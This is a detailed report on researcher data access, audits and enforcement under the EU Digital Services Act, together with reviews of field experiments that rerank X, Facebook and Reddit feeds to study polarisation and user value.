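The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024, but researchers could not use paragraph 4 until the delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes this as a 20-month wait. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the main topics were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official told MLex that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

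One rejected team has described its experience in detail. Two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish one turned them down on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven points, as Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, recount:

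- They didn't prove their status as researchers.
- They wrote too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They didn't show that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They didn't justify the data and the time frames well enough.
- They didn't explain what they would publish in a way that dealt with data protection.

The researchers admit that some of these problems were their own mistake. All of them worked full-time at universities, but they had sent proof of this in a language that isn't official in Ireland. Other problems were harder to foresee. They had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that the Dutch coordinator's opinion wasn't binding and that Irish law governed the whole case. They had also applied before the Irish guidance existed. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure run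 by the university, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the start.

Two accounts from September 2026 disagree about whether anyone has since obtained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using it to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Twelve days later, Weller told the Hamburg conference that coordinators had not approved any paragraph 4 applications.

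Weller is almost certainly right about approvals. Vermeulen and Lemoine link to a press release from the day the rules took effect, in which AlgorithmWatch announced that it was requesting data from Google. It had sent the request to the German coordinator, which could only assess it and pass it on. Google has its EU base in Ireland, so the decision belongs to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator both awards vetted status and makes the request to the platform. Matheson reported in 2026, some time after February, that it had not yet used this power. Nothing in AlgorithmWatch's own account suggests that it had received access. The latest official count of applications is 49, from May, and Weller's statement is the latest on approvals.

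The Irish regulator is a bottleneck. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025 (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025), including most of the large social networks. Smaller coordinators have also had difficulties. The Czech coordinator, CTU, told applicants in an undated notice, *Vetted researcher*, that it could not process requests for vetted status, though Czech researchers can apply directly to Ireland.

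It is too early to call paragraph 4 a failure, because every application so far has also been a test of new rules. But the delay matters especially for claims about ranking, because platforms change their formulas so often that the feed will probably be different by the time a vetted researcher has the data. The company can then say that the findings are out of date.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

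The Commission's enforcement has so far concerned public data under paragraph 12. In its most advanced case, it issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X had applied overly restrictive eligibility rules to researchers seeking access, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The fine also covered X's paid verification badges and its advertising archive.

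The reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in the US released a partly redacted copy of what it called a secret "censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

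The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Neither had received a DSA fine by 9 December 2026. On that date Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, put total DSA fines at €870 million, with 86% against the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu and the remaining 14% (€120 million) against X.

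Researchers have also gone to court. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, wanted X's public data to study bots and foreign interference before Hungary's 2026 election, and X refused. On 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to provide the data without quota limits until the end of June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Hausfeld, one of the firms that brought the case, argues in *Data access under the DSA* that researchers have their own right to data, which German courts can enforce. Suing could be faster than waiting for the Commission, whose case against X took 17 months from preliminary findings to fine. It helps less with non-public data, for which researchers first need a coordinator's approval.

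The rules may change again. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation for its review of the DSA, which also covers the role of outside groups in enforcement.

### The UK and the United States

British researchers have no working equivalent of paragraph 4. In September 2026, an expert taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, concluded that these researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The taskforce's proposals are meant to help create a secure system for access in the UK.

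*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that the problem of data access has grown. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. Meta has agreed to default time limits for American teenagers in a legal settlement, and the British government expects similar protections in the UK. Boutopoulou questions who will be able to check independently whether these protections work, since without access to the data, mainly Meta could do so.

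The United States has no federal law that gives researchers a right to platform data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill first proposed in 2021, would have created one, but Congress hasn't passed it. Minnesota's law on product experiments makes results available without an application, but it doesn't give researchers the underlying records. When the question is whether a ranking change left users better off, published summaries with group sizes and margins of error could be more useful than detailed data that only a few researchers are allowed to see. American and British universities that study risks in the EU can also apply under Article 40, and their applications would join the same queue in Dublin.

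## Paid audits and official investigations in the EU

Auditors and regulators already have the kind of access that researchers are still waiting for. Every very large platform must hire an auditor once a year, and the European Commission can demand internal documents from any platform it investigates. But both check whether companies comply with the DSA, which does not require a feed to serve its users well, so they examine long-term user value only where one of the law's specific duties involves it.

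### The yearly audit

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the safeguards: an auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, work for it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

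An auditor can see far more than a vetted researcher. The company must give the auditor access to its risk analyses, internal controls, algorithmic systems, test environments, premises and staff, and let the auditor choose its own samples. The auditor can also ask for any A/B tests or satisfaction surveys that are relevant to one of the company's duties.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which a separate Commission regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of certainty based on sufficient evidence. An auditor who can't reach that level has to explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the company must respond within a month and justify rejecting any recommendation. It then publishes the audit report and its response, but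 can remove confidential passages.

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert's December 2025 article for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. All except the auditors of X and Wikipedia followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. Auditors following it inspect documents, watch staff carry out procedures, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some procedures themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods suit systems that don't change after the audit. Feeds keep changing. X, for example, changed its penalty on "not interested" clicks four times in four months.

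### One audit, from duty to verdict

EY's 2024 audit of YouTube is a useful example because YouTube says it ranks videos partly by predicted survey ratings.

Article 27(3) requires a platform that offers several recommender options to let users choose between them, and change their choice, at any time. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute analysis, reports that EY tested this on YouTube by reviewing screenshots of the steps a user goes through and comparing recommendations before and after a change of options. EY "determined that the user's selected options influence the main parameters" and reached a positive conclusion. Chapman considers this the most robust of the tests used on different platforms, because EY checked the recommendations as well as the menu.

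However, Solarova and colleagues point out that EY didn't measure how large the influence was. To tell a setting's effect from the feed's ordinary variation, an auditor needs to know how much the recommendations differ between two loads with identical settings. Suppose an auditor loads 100 recommended videos, switches off one setting and loads 100 more, of which 85 are the same. If two loads with identical settings also share only 85 videos, the 15 different videos are no sign that the setting did anything.

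EY then audited YouTube's compliance with Articles 34 and 35, which require YouTube to assess and reduce systemic risks. It inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and YouTube's reasons for the probability and severity it gave each risk. It also compared the recommender system's documentation and code with YouTube's public description, and found that the main parameters matched. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a June 2025 review for the DSA Observatory, Holznagel concludes that EY probably never formed its own view of the risks.

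The comparison with the code is most relevant to YouTube's claim about surveys. If satisfaction surveys were among the parameters EY checked, an outside auditor has confirmed that the ranking uses them. But a survey term would pass the same check even if it had almost no effect on the feed.

EY also rules out any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because, it says, algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG's and Deloitte's reports include similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since doubt about whether an algorithm works as intended is a good reason to test it. An outsider therefore can't cite EY's positive conclusions as evidence that YouTube's ranking achieves what the company says it does.

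### What reviewers found

Zornetta and Albert each examined all 19 reports from the first round, and Holznagel read most of them. Solarova and colleagues analysed the four reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Chapman focused on how auditors handled recommender systems, with examples from six platforms. They examined different parts of the law, but all found that the auditors relied heavily on what the companies told them.

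The DSA requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems but leaves room for argument about what those are. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, had warned that companies could supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". Chapman reports that TikTok took the main parameters to be "broad categories of signals" and Snap chose the "primary factors determining output", while YouTube and X offered no definition. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations, and Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

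Auditors can miss real problems this way. Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and campaign groups had complained that the apps didn't keep this setting once a user had chosen it. EY's audit didn't mention the problem. To report it, EY would first have had to decide that offering such a feed includes keeping the user's setting.

Many of the tests were also very small. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and saw that a receipt arrived. If Facebook failed to send receipts for 5% of reports, a single test would miss this 95% of the time. EY would need 59 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. One test may be enough for an automatic step that always works the same way, but a personalised feed behaves differently for each user.

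Platforms' own explanations are a poor substitute for testing. In an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who only compared TikTok's description of its system with its documentation could easily have missed this.

Verdicts on the same duty also depended on how much evidence the auditor required, so a company can do better with a less demanding auditor. KPMG wrote that it couldn't tell whether TikTok's recommender options had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems, and it gave a negative conclusion. EY established that the options on Facebook and Instagram existed and were easy to reach, and gave positive conclusions in two nearly identical reports.

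The reports omit what matters most for claims about user value. Chapman found hardly any discussion of the platforms' own data, such as ranking weights or surveys about items and users. The auditors checked whether companies describe their parameters and offer options, but not whether what a company optimises for is good for its users.

Auditors did much better at checking figures. Zornetta found that, at nearly all the platforms, they had identified material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures, which cover matters such as content removals and moderation staff. Checking published figures against internal records is ordinary work for an accounting firm. If a law required platforms to publish the results of a holdout experiment, the same firms could probably check the group sizes, the number of survey answers and the averages quite well.

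(All these reviews concern the first round of reports, from late 2024, although Albert also took an early look at the second, from November 2025. Platforms were due to publish a third round in late 2026.)

### The auditors' side

Auditors had reasons to be cautious. Financial auditors apply standards developed over decades, while DSA auditors had to decide for themselves what counts as a diligent assessment of the risks to mental health. As Zornetta recounts, the large firms warned the Commission in 2023 that if each auditor defined its own criteria, the results would be hard to compare and the auditors' independence might suffer. The Commission left the criteria open anyway so that good practice could develop.

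The Commission's audit rules also lead auditors to focus on procedure. They explain at length how to review a company's risk assessment process, but require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that auditors should have had such doubts because of what whistleblowers, journalists and researchers had already reported about recommender systems. He also thinks it would be healthy for auditors to interpret the law differently from one another, as lower courts do with a new statute. Solarova and colleagues want more consistency but accept that rigid standards might not suit platforms that differ so much.

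The vagueness of the law is a good excuse for not ruling on whether YouTube's feed harms people. But reporting how much a setting changes the feed takes measurement rather than legal interpretation, so vagueness is a weaker excuse for leaving that out.

The auditors' conduct is harder to defend where the Commission was already investigating a platform. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, including the main duties on systemic risk in both cases. The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

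Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for these gaps, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor can also limit a conclusion to the evidence it has seen. Under the policy, auditors give the least scrutiny to the duties most in doubt, possibly for years if the company appeals.

### How X replaced its auditor

The Commission had opened its case against X in December 2023, but X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, still reached conclusions on the duties under investigation. It was the only auditor to give a platform negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" that X had assessed its risks robustly and effectively. It found gaps in how X had examined the influence of its recommender system. X also said it had separately assessed data-related risks but couldn't produce that assessment.

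FTI also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to examine the risk of leaving the posts up as well as the benefit of showing them less.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the law was unclear and the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Albert reports that BDO gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating possible breaches. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

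This doesn't prove that X dropped FTI because of its criticism, but other audit firms can see that the one firm to fail a client on systemic risk lost that client a year later. If a public body assigned auditors and the platforms still paid them, auditors would have much less reason to please the companies they audit.

FTI's work wasn't rigorous in every respect. According to Chapman, it abandoned its planned tests of X's recommender options because it lacked the resources. FTI also concluded, after reviewing X's internal processes, that the company was giving researchers proper access to public data. The Commission disagreed and later fined X partly for its restrictions on researchers. Holznagel notes that X may also have had more problems to find than other platforms.

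Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the platform shows them. Such tests would have shown whether X's options worked and how much YouTube's settings change what users see. But they can't measure long-term user value, because simulated users have no considered wishes that a feed could meet.

### What regulators can demand

Under Article 40(3) of the DSA, the Commission or the national coordinator in the country where a very large platform is based can require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including its recommender systems. This means the Commission doesn't have to rely on an auditor the company chose. The requirement to explain testing is important because it should cover the A/B tests and holdouts that most claims about user value are based on.

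The Commission can also send formal requests for information, interview people who consent, and inspect a company's premises. During an inspection, it can copy records and ask for explanations of algorithms and business practices. If a company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, even through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. The risk of a fine makes an answer to the Commission more credible than the same statement in a company blog post.

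The Commission could ask YouTube how much a predicted five-star rating adds to a video's score and how much that figure varies between videos. It could also ask for every test in the past two years in which surveyed satisfaction and watch time moved in opposite directions, and whether YouTube launched the change being tested. YouTube could answer without new research if it kept the records.

The Commission can use these powers only in connection with a duty in the DSA, and a platform doesn't breach one merely because its feed could be much better. No provision expressly lets the Commission order a company to run a new experiment. It must also protect business secrets, so a company's answers may help it reach a decision without becoming public. The reasoning behind the fine on X, for example, became public only because a US congressional committee released it.

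### The cases on addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design breaches the DSA because it is addictive. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for many parents. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and change its recommender system.

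Very similar preliminary findings against Meta followed on 10 July (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought that Meta, too, had ignored available information about minors' use at night, and that it hadn't considered how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to excessive use. The Commission suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

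The Commission assessed both companies using their risk assessments, internal data and documents, their answers to its requests, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. This is a much broader range of evidence than any outside researcher has had. However, the Commission's announcements describe only the kinds of evidence and give no figures, so readers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

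*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Meta can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before any decision. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable and the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic.

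The Commission asked Meta for a less engagement-oriented system six months after Meta announced that Reels was moving beyond likes and watch time. The request and the announcement are compatible, because a feed can use surveys more and still depend mainly on engagement. The Commission also opened its case in May 2024, so some of its evidence may predate the change.

A final decision against either company wouldn't by itself show that another feed would serve users better. Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess risks diligently and take reasonable measures against them. The Commission can win by showing that TikTok had figures on night-time use and left them out of its assessment. To prove that the feed itself made people worse off, the Commission would have to compare people who used it with similar people who used a different feed.

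### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission addressed ranking more directly on 6 November 2026, when it published preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who interacts with one type of video gets more and more of it, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

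Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One "what I eat in a day" video is harmless to most people, but hundreds in a row may not be. The Commission collected TikTok's internal records, studied about 20,000 videos, and brought in mental health professionals and system-design specialists to help. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

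Investigators can plausibly check a claim about what a feed shows without seeing the ranking formula. For example, they can press "not interested" on a run of diet videos and count how many such videos appear over the following days. The Commission says that this button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. If so, a user's stated wish has little lasting influence when it conflicts with viewing time, which is useful evidence of how much weight the ranking gives it. But the Commission keeps its exact testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

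Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, a public document at issue in the dispute. In the assessment, TikTok recognises that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm well-being. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", in which its models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. It rates the risk as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, but these ratings cover a whole category that also includes extended use and dangerous challenges.

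TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether dispersion works. TikTok also reports how many people used its tools, but not whether the tools changed what those people saw.

Better evidence may exist inside TikTok. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, an internal TikTok review showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with everyone else could show whether the changes reduced repetition, and the Commission can request the results under Article 40(3). The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it left millions of people without a protection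 that TikTok itself thought they might need.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop relying on viewing time. This fits the Knight-Georgetown Institute's view that stated preferences should come first. The change may not leave most users better off, since few people use the controls. A randomised trial could settle this before TikTok changed the feed for everyone.

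None of these cases had led to a fine against TikTok or Meta by 9 December 2026. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover. The Commission took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine against X. At that pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in July 2027, the Meta case in December 2027 and the case on TikTok's feed in April 2028. The Commission is still investigating whether Facebook and Instagram lead minors into rabbit holes.

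Officials have used what they learned from TikTok in a proposed law. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Read literally, "solely" would let a platform comply by adding a survey prediction that almost never changes the order of the feed.

### Which propositions each can reach

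An auditor and the Commission can both examine a platform's claim more thoroughly than the published reports and findings suggest, but they face the same obstacle.

| Proposition | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| The measure exists | Yes, from code and documents | Yes, and it can fine a company for false answers |
| It carries weight | Yes in principle, from code and launch records | Yes, from the same records and from interviews |
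| It is valid | Only with a separate survey of users | Partly, with experts and independent surveys |
| Ranking by it has the claimed effect | Only if the company ran a suitable experiment | The same, though it can show specific harms without one |
| The effect lasts | Only if the company ran a long experiment | The same |

Auditors mainly lack a reason to examine the first two propositions. EY has already compared YouTube's code with its public description, and calculating how much each signal matters would be a modest extra step. The Commission could encourage such checks by adding adjusted weights and the metrics for launch decisions to its audit rules, which are easier to change than the DSA itself.

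Validity is harder to check because it depends on what users want on reflection. The Commission would have to ask them, since the company's files cannot establish this. Its experts can judge whether a long run of diet videos is bad for a vulnerable teenager, but they are no better placed than anyone else to say whether an ordinary adult would, after some thought, have preferred a different feed that evening.

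The last two both need an experiment, and a company may never have run the right one. Unlike an auditor, the Commission can close a case by accepting binding commitments. It did so with TikTok's advertising transparency in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok or Meta could offer to run a year-long test comparing the current feed with one that gives less weight to viewing time, include extra people from high-risk groups, and publish the results. The Commission could then make that promise binding.

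## Experiments on live feeds

Outside researchers can run experiments on live feeds without waiting for a company or regulator to act. With users' consent, they can change what some people see and compare them with a random group whose feeds stay the same. Teams with no access to a platform's servers have done this on X, Facebook and Reddit, though they could change only the parts of a feed they could reach.

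### How a browser extension changes a feed

A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, that people add to a web browser. When someone opens a feed on a computer, the platform's server sends a list of posts and the browser displays them. An extension can change the list in between. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to do this and provide working code for X:

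1. The extension intercepts the list before the page displays it.
2. It picks out the posts that matter for the experiment, such as political ones, and scores them. A keyword search may be enough, or the extension can send the posts to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.
3. It moves posts up or down, removes some or adds others, and passes the new list to the page.
4. From time to time it inserts a survey question that looks like a post but has a different colour.

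Questions in the feed capture reactions that may fade within hours. Researchers can add longer surveys before and after the experiment, and the extension can record likes, shares and time spent. This gives outsiders, on a small scale, the logs, survey answers and randomly assigned groups that normally only the platform has.

Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Someone who does 40% of their scrolling on a computer gets the ordinary feed for the other 60%. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured effect for that person will be only 40% of what it would be if the new ranking applied on all their devices.

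Researchers also lack access to the platform's inventory, the full pool of posts that could appear in a feed. They can reorder the posts the platform has already chosen, but those may all have been chosen for predicted engagement. In the earlier example, an extension could put post A above post B, but it couldn't find post C, which the user would value most. Researchers can therefore push bad posts down more easily than they can find good ones to move up. They can add posts from public accounts they monitor or from other participants' feeds, but they must avoid showing one person's private posts to another.

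An extension also can't change the feeds of a whole community at once, or give creators a reason to post different things. If a platform began to reward constructive posts, creators might write more of them, but they might also learn to fake them, as people on X learned to write posts designed to attract replies. A small experiment can't show which would happen.

### What Twitter's ranking picked and what users wanted

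*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each user, without altering anyone's feed: the first ten that the algorithm had picked, and the first ten that the user would have seen in chronological order from the accounts they followed. The user then judged all of these tweets in random order. The study had 806 US participants, some of whom took part more than once, and 1,730 sessions in total.

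One question was whether people wanted to see tweets like the one shown when they used Twitter. The algorithm's picks scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological tweets overall, and 0.18 lower among political tweets. Ranking has a much larger effect on how much people use the service, as Twitter's long-running chronological group showed, so large gains in use came with almost no gain in stated preference. The overall result still favours the algorithm, which fits Jonathan Stray's remark to Hendrix that ranking by engagement is "not universally bad for users".

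The algorithm also selected political tweets that were more often angry (62%, compared with 52% in the chronological feed) and more often hostile towards the other side (46%, compared with 38%). Its selections made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents. However, they also made readers slightly happier and included more tweets from the other side, so the algorithm didn't create a filter bubble.

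Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But hostility fell mainly because the new feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Many users evidently prefer not to hear from their opponents. The team found that breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile tweet removed much of this problem without making the feed any less wanted.

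The simulation is the closest these studies come to comparing an engagement feed with a feed built on what users say they value, but it probably makes the second feed look better than a real one would. The team ranked tweets by users' actual answers, whereas a platform has to predict those answers and may do so poorly. On the other hand, the simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it could have missed posts that users would have liked far more. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been glad of it a month later.

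### Less political hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used their extension to change real feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

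The study lasted ten days, and nothing changed for the first three. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for half of the 727 people in one experiment. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added flagged posts to the feeds of about half. The first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and the second saw 23% more.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much people dislike the other party. Participants rated their feelings towards its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts rated them 2.1 points warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79).

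These effects amount to only two points on a 100-point scale, though Piccardi and colleagues' comparison to about three years of change in US polarisation makes them sound large. The true effects could be close to zero or twice as big. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostility had as much effect as a 91% reduction, but with intervals this wide, chance could easily explain the similarity.

People with fewer flagged posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.7) when asked in their feed. But in the survey after the experiment, the groups didn't differ in the emotions they remembered having on social media. A company measuring long-term user value could therefore show a clear benefit if it asked people as they scrolled, but none if it asked them the day after the test ended.

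It is less clear whether the change reduced engagement. In the 2024 version of the paper, people with fewer flagged posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, but no difference in engagement was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with fewer flagged posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Any loss was probably small. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* adds that nobody knows whether the effects on attitudes last. The study focused on politics and emotions, not on whether participants thought the altered feed was better.

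### Five alternative algorithms on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a far larger experiment. Between September 2024 and February 2025, their extension changed the feeds of US desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The 9,386 participants kept the platforms' own rankings or got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition judged by academics:

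- Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
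- Add News inserts stories from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows how each group differed from the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
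| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance on its own.

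The estimated effect on well-being was close to zero (−0.003 SD), and the standard error implies a true average effect between −0.04 and +0.03 SD. The study therefore rules out an average change as large as 0.05 SD, but not the smaller changes that are typical when ranking is altered. The result is an average over five quite different algorithms and applies only to their use on computers.

"Reported experience" is the measure closest to user value. Participants said whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful on each platform, had a meaningful connection with others, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Their combined answers got worse by 0.038 SD, about three times the standard error. This is statistically firmer than the fall in polarisation, which was just over twice its standard error. The paper's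 subtitle describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", but the reduction seems to have come with a slightly worse experience for some users.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the loss. This may be because both insert posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removes posts that the user may have wanted. The index may also mismeasure the effect of news, because people can be glad they saw a report that they call bad for the world. Outside researchers therefore have the same difficulty as platforms in finding a valid measure of user value, and users don't necessarily value a prosocial ranking.

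Stray and colleagues report that, across all treatments, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so the rise is roughly 11%. The team concludes that a platform's ranking isn't always the best trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. That may be right, but the extension measured time only on computers, so some people may have moved part of their scrolling from their phones to their computers.

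(There may also be an error in these time figures. They are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to the paper's results for the two Uprank Bridging algorithms alone. The simple average of all five is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The published averages for polarisation and experience do match the five rows. The directions would stay the same, but the rise on X would be less than half as large.)

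Six months is long for an outside experiment, but participants' feeds had been changed for only about three to four months when they took the final survey in mid-January. The two Uprank Bridging algorithms had started in early September and the other three in October. Three to four months is probably enough for most effects on use to appear, though not for effects that take a year.

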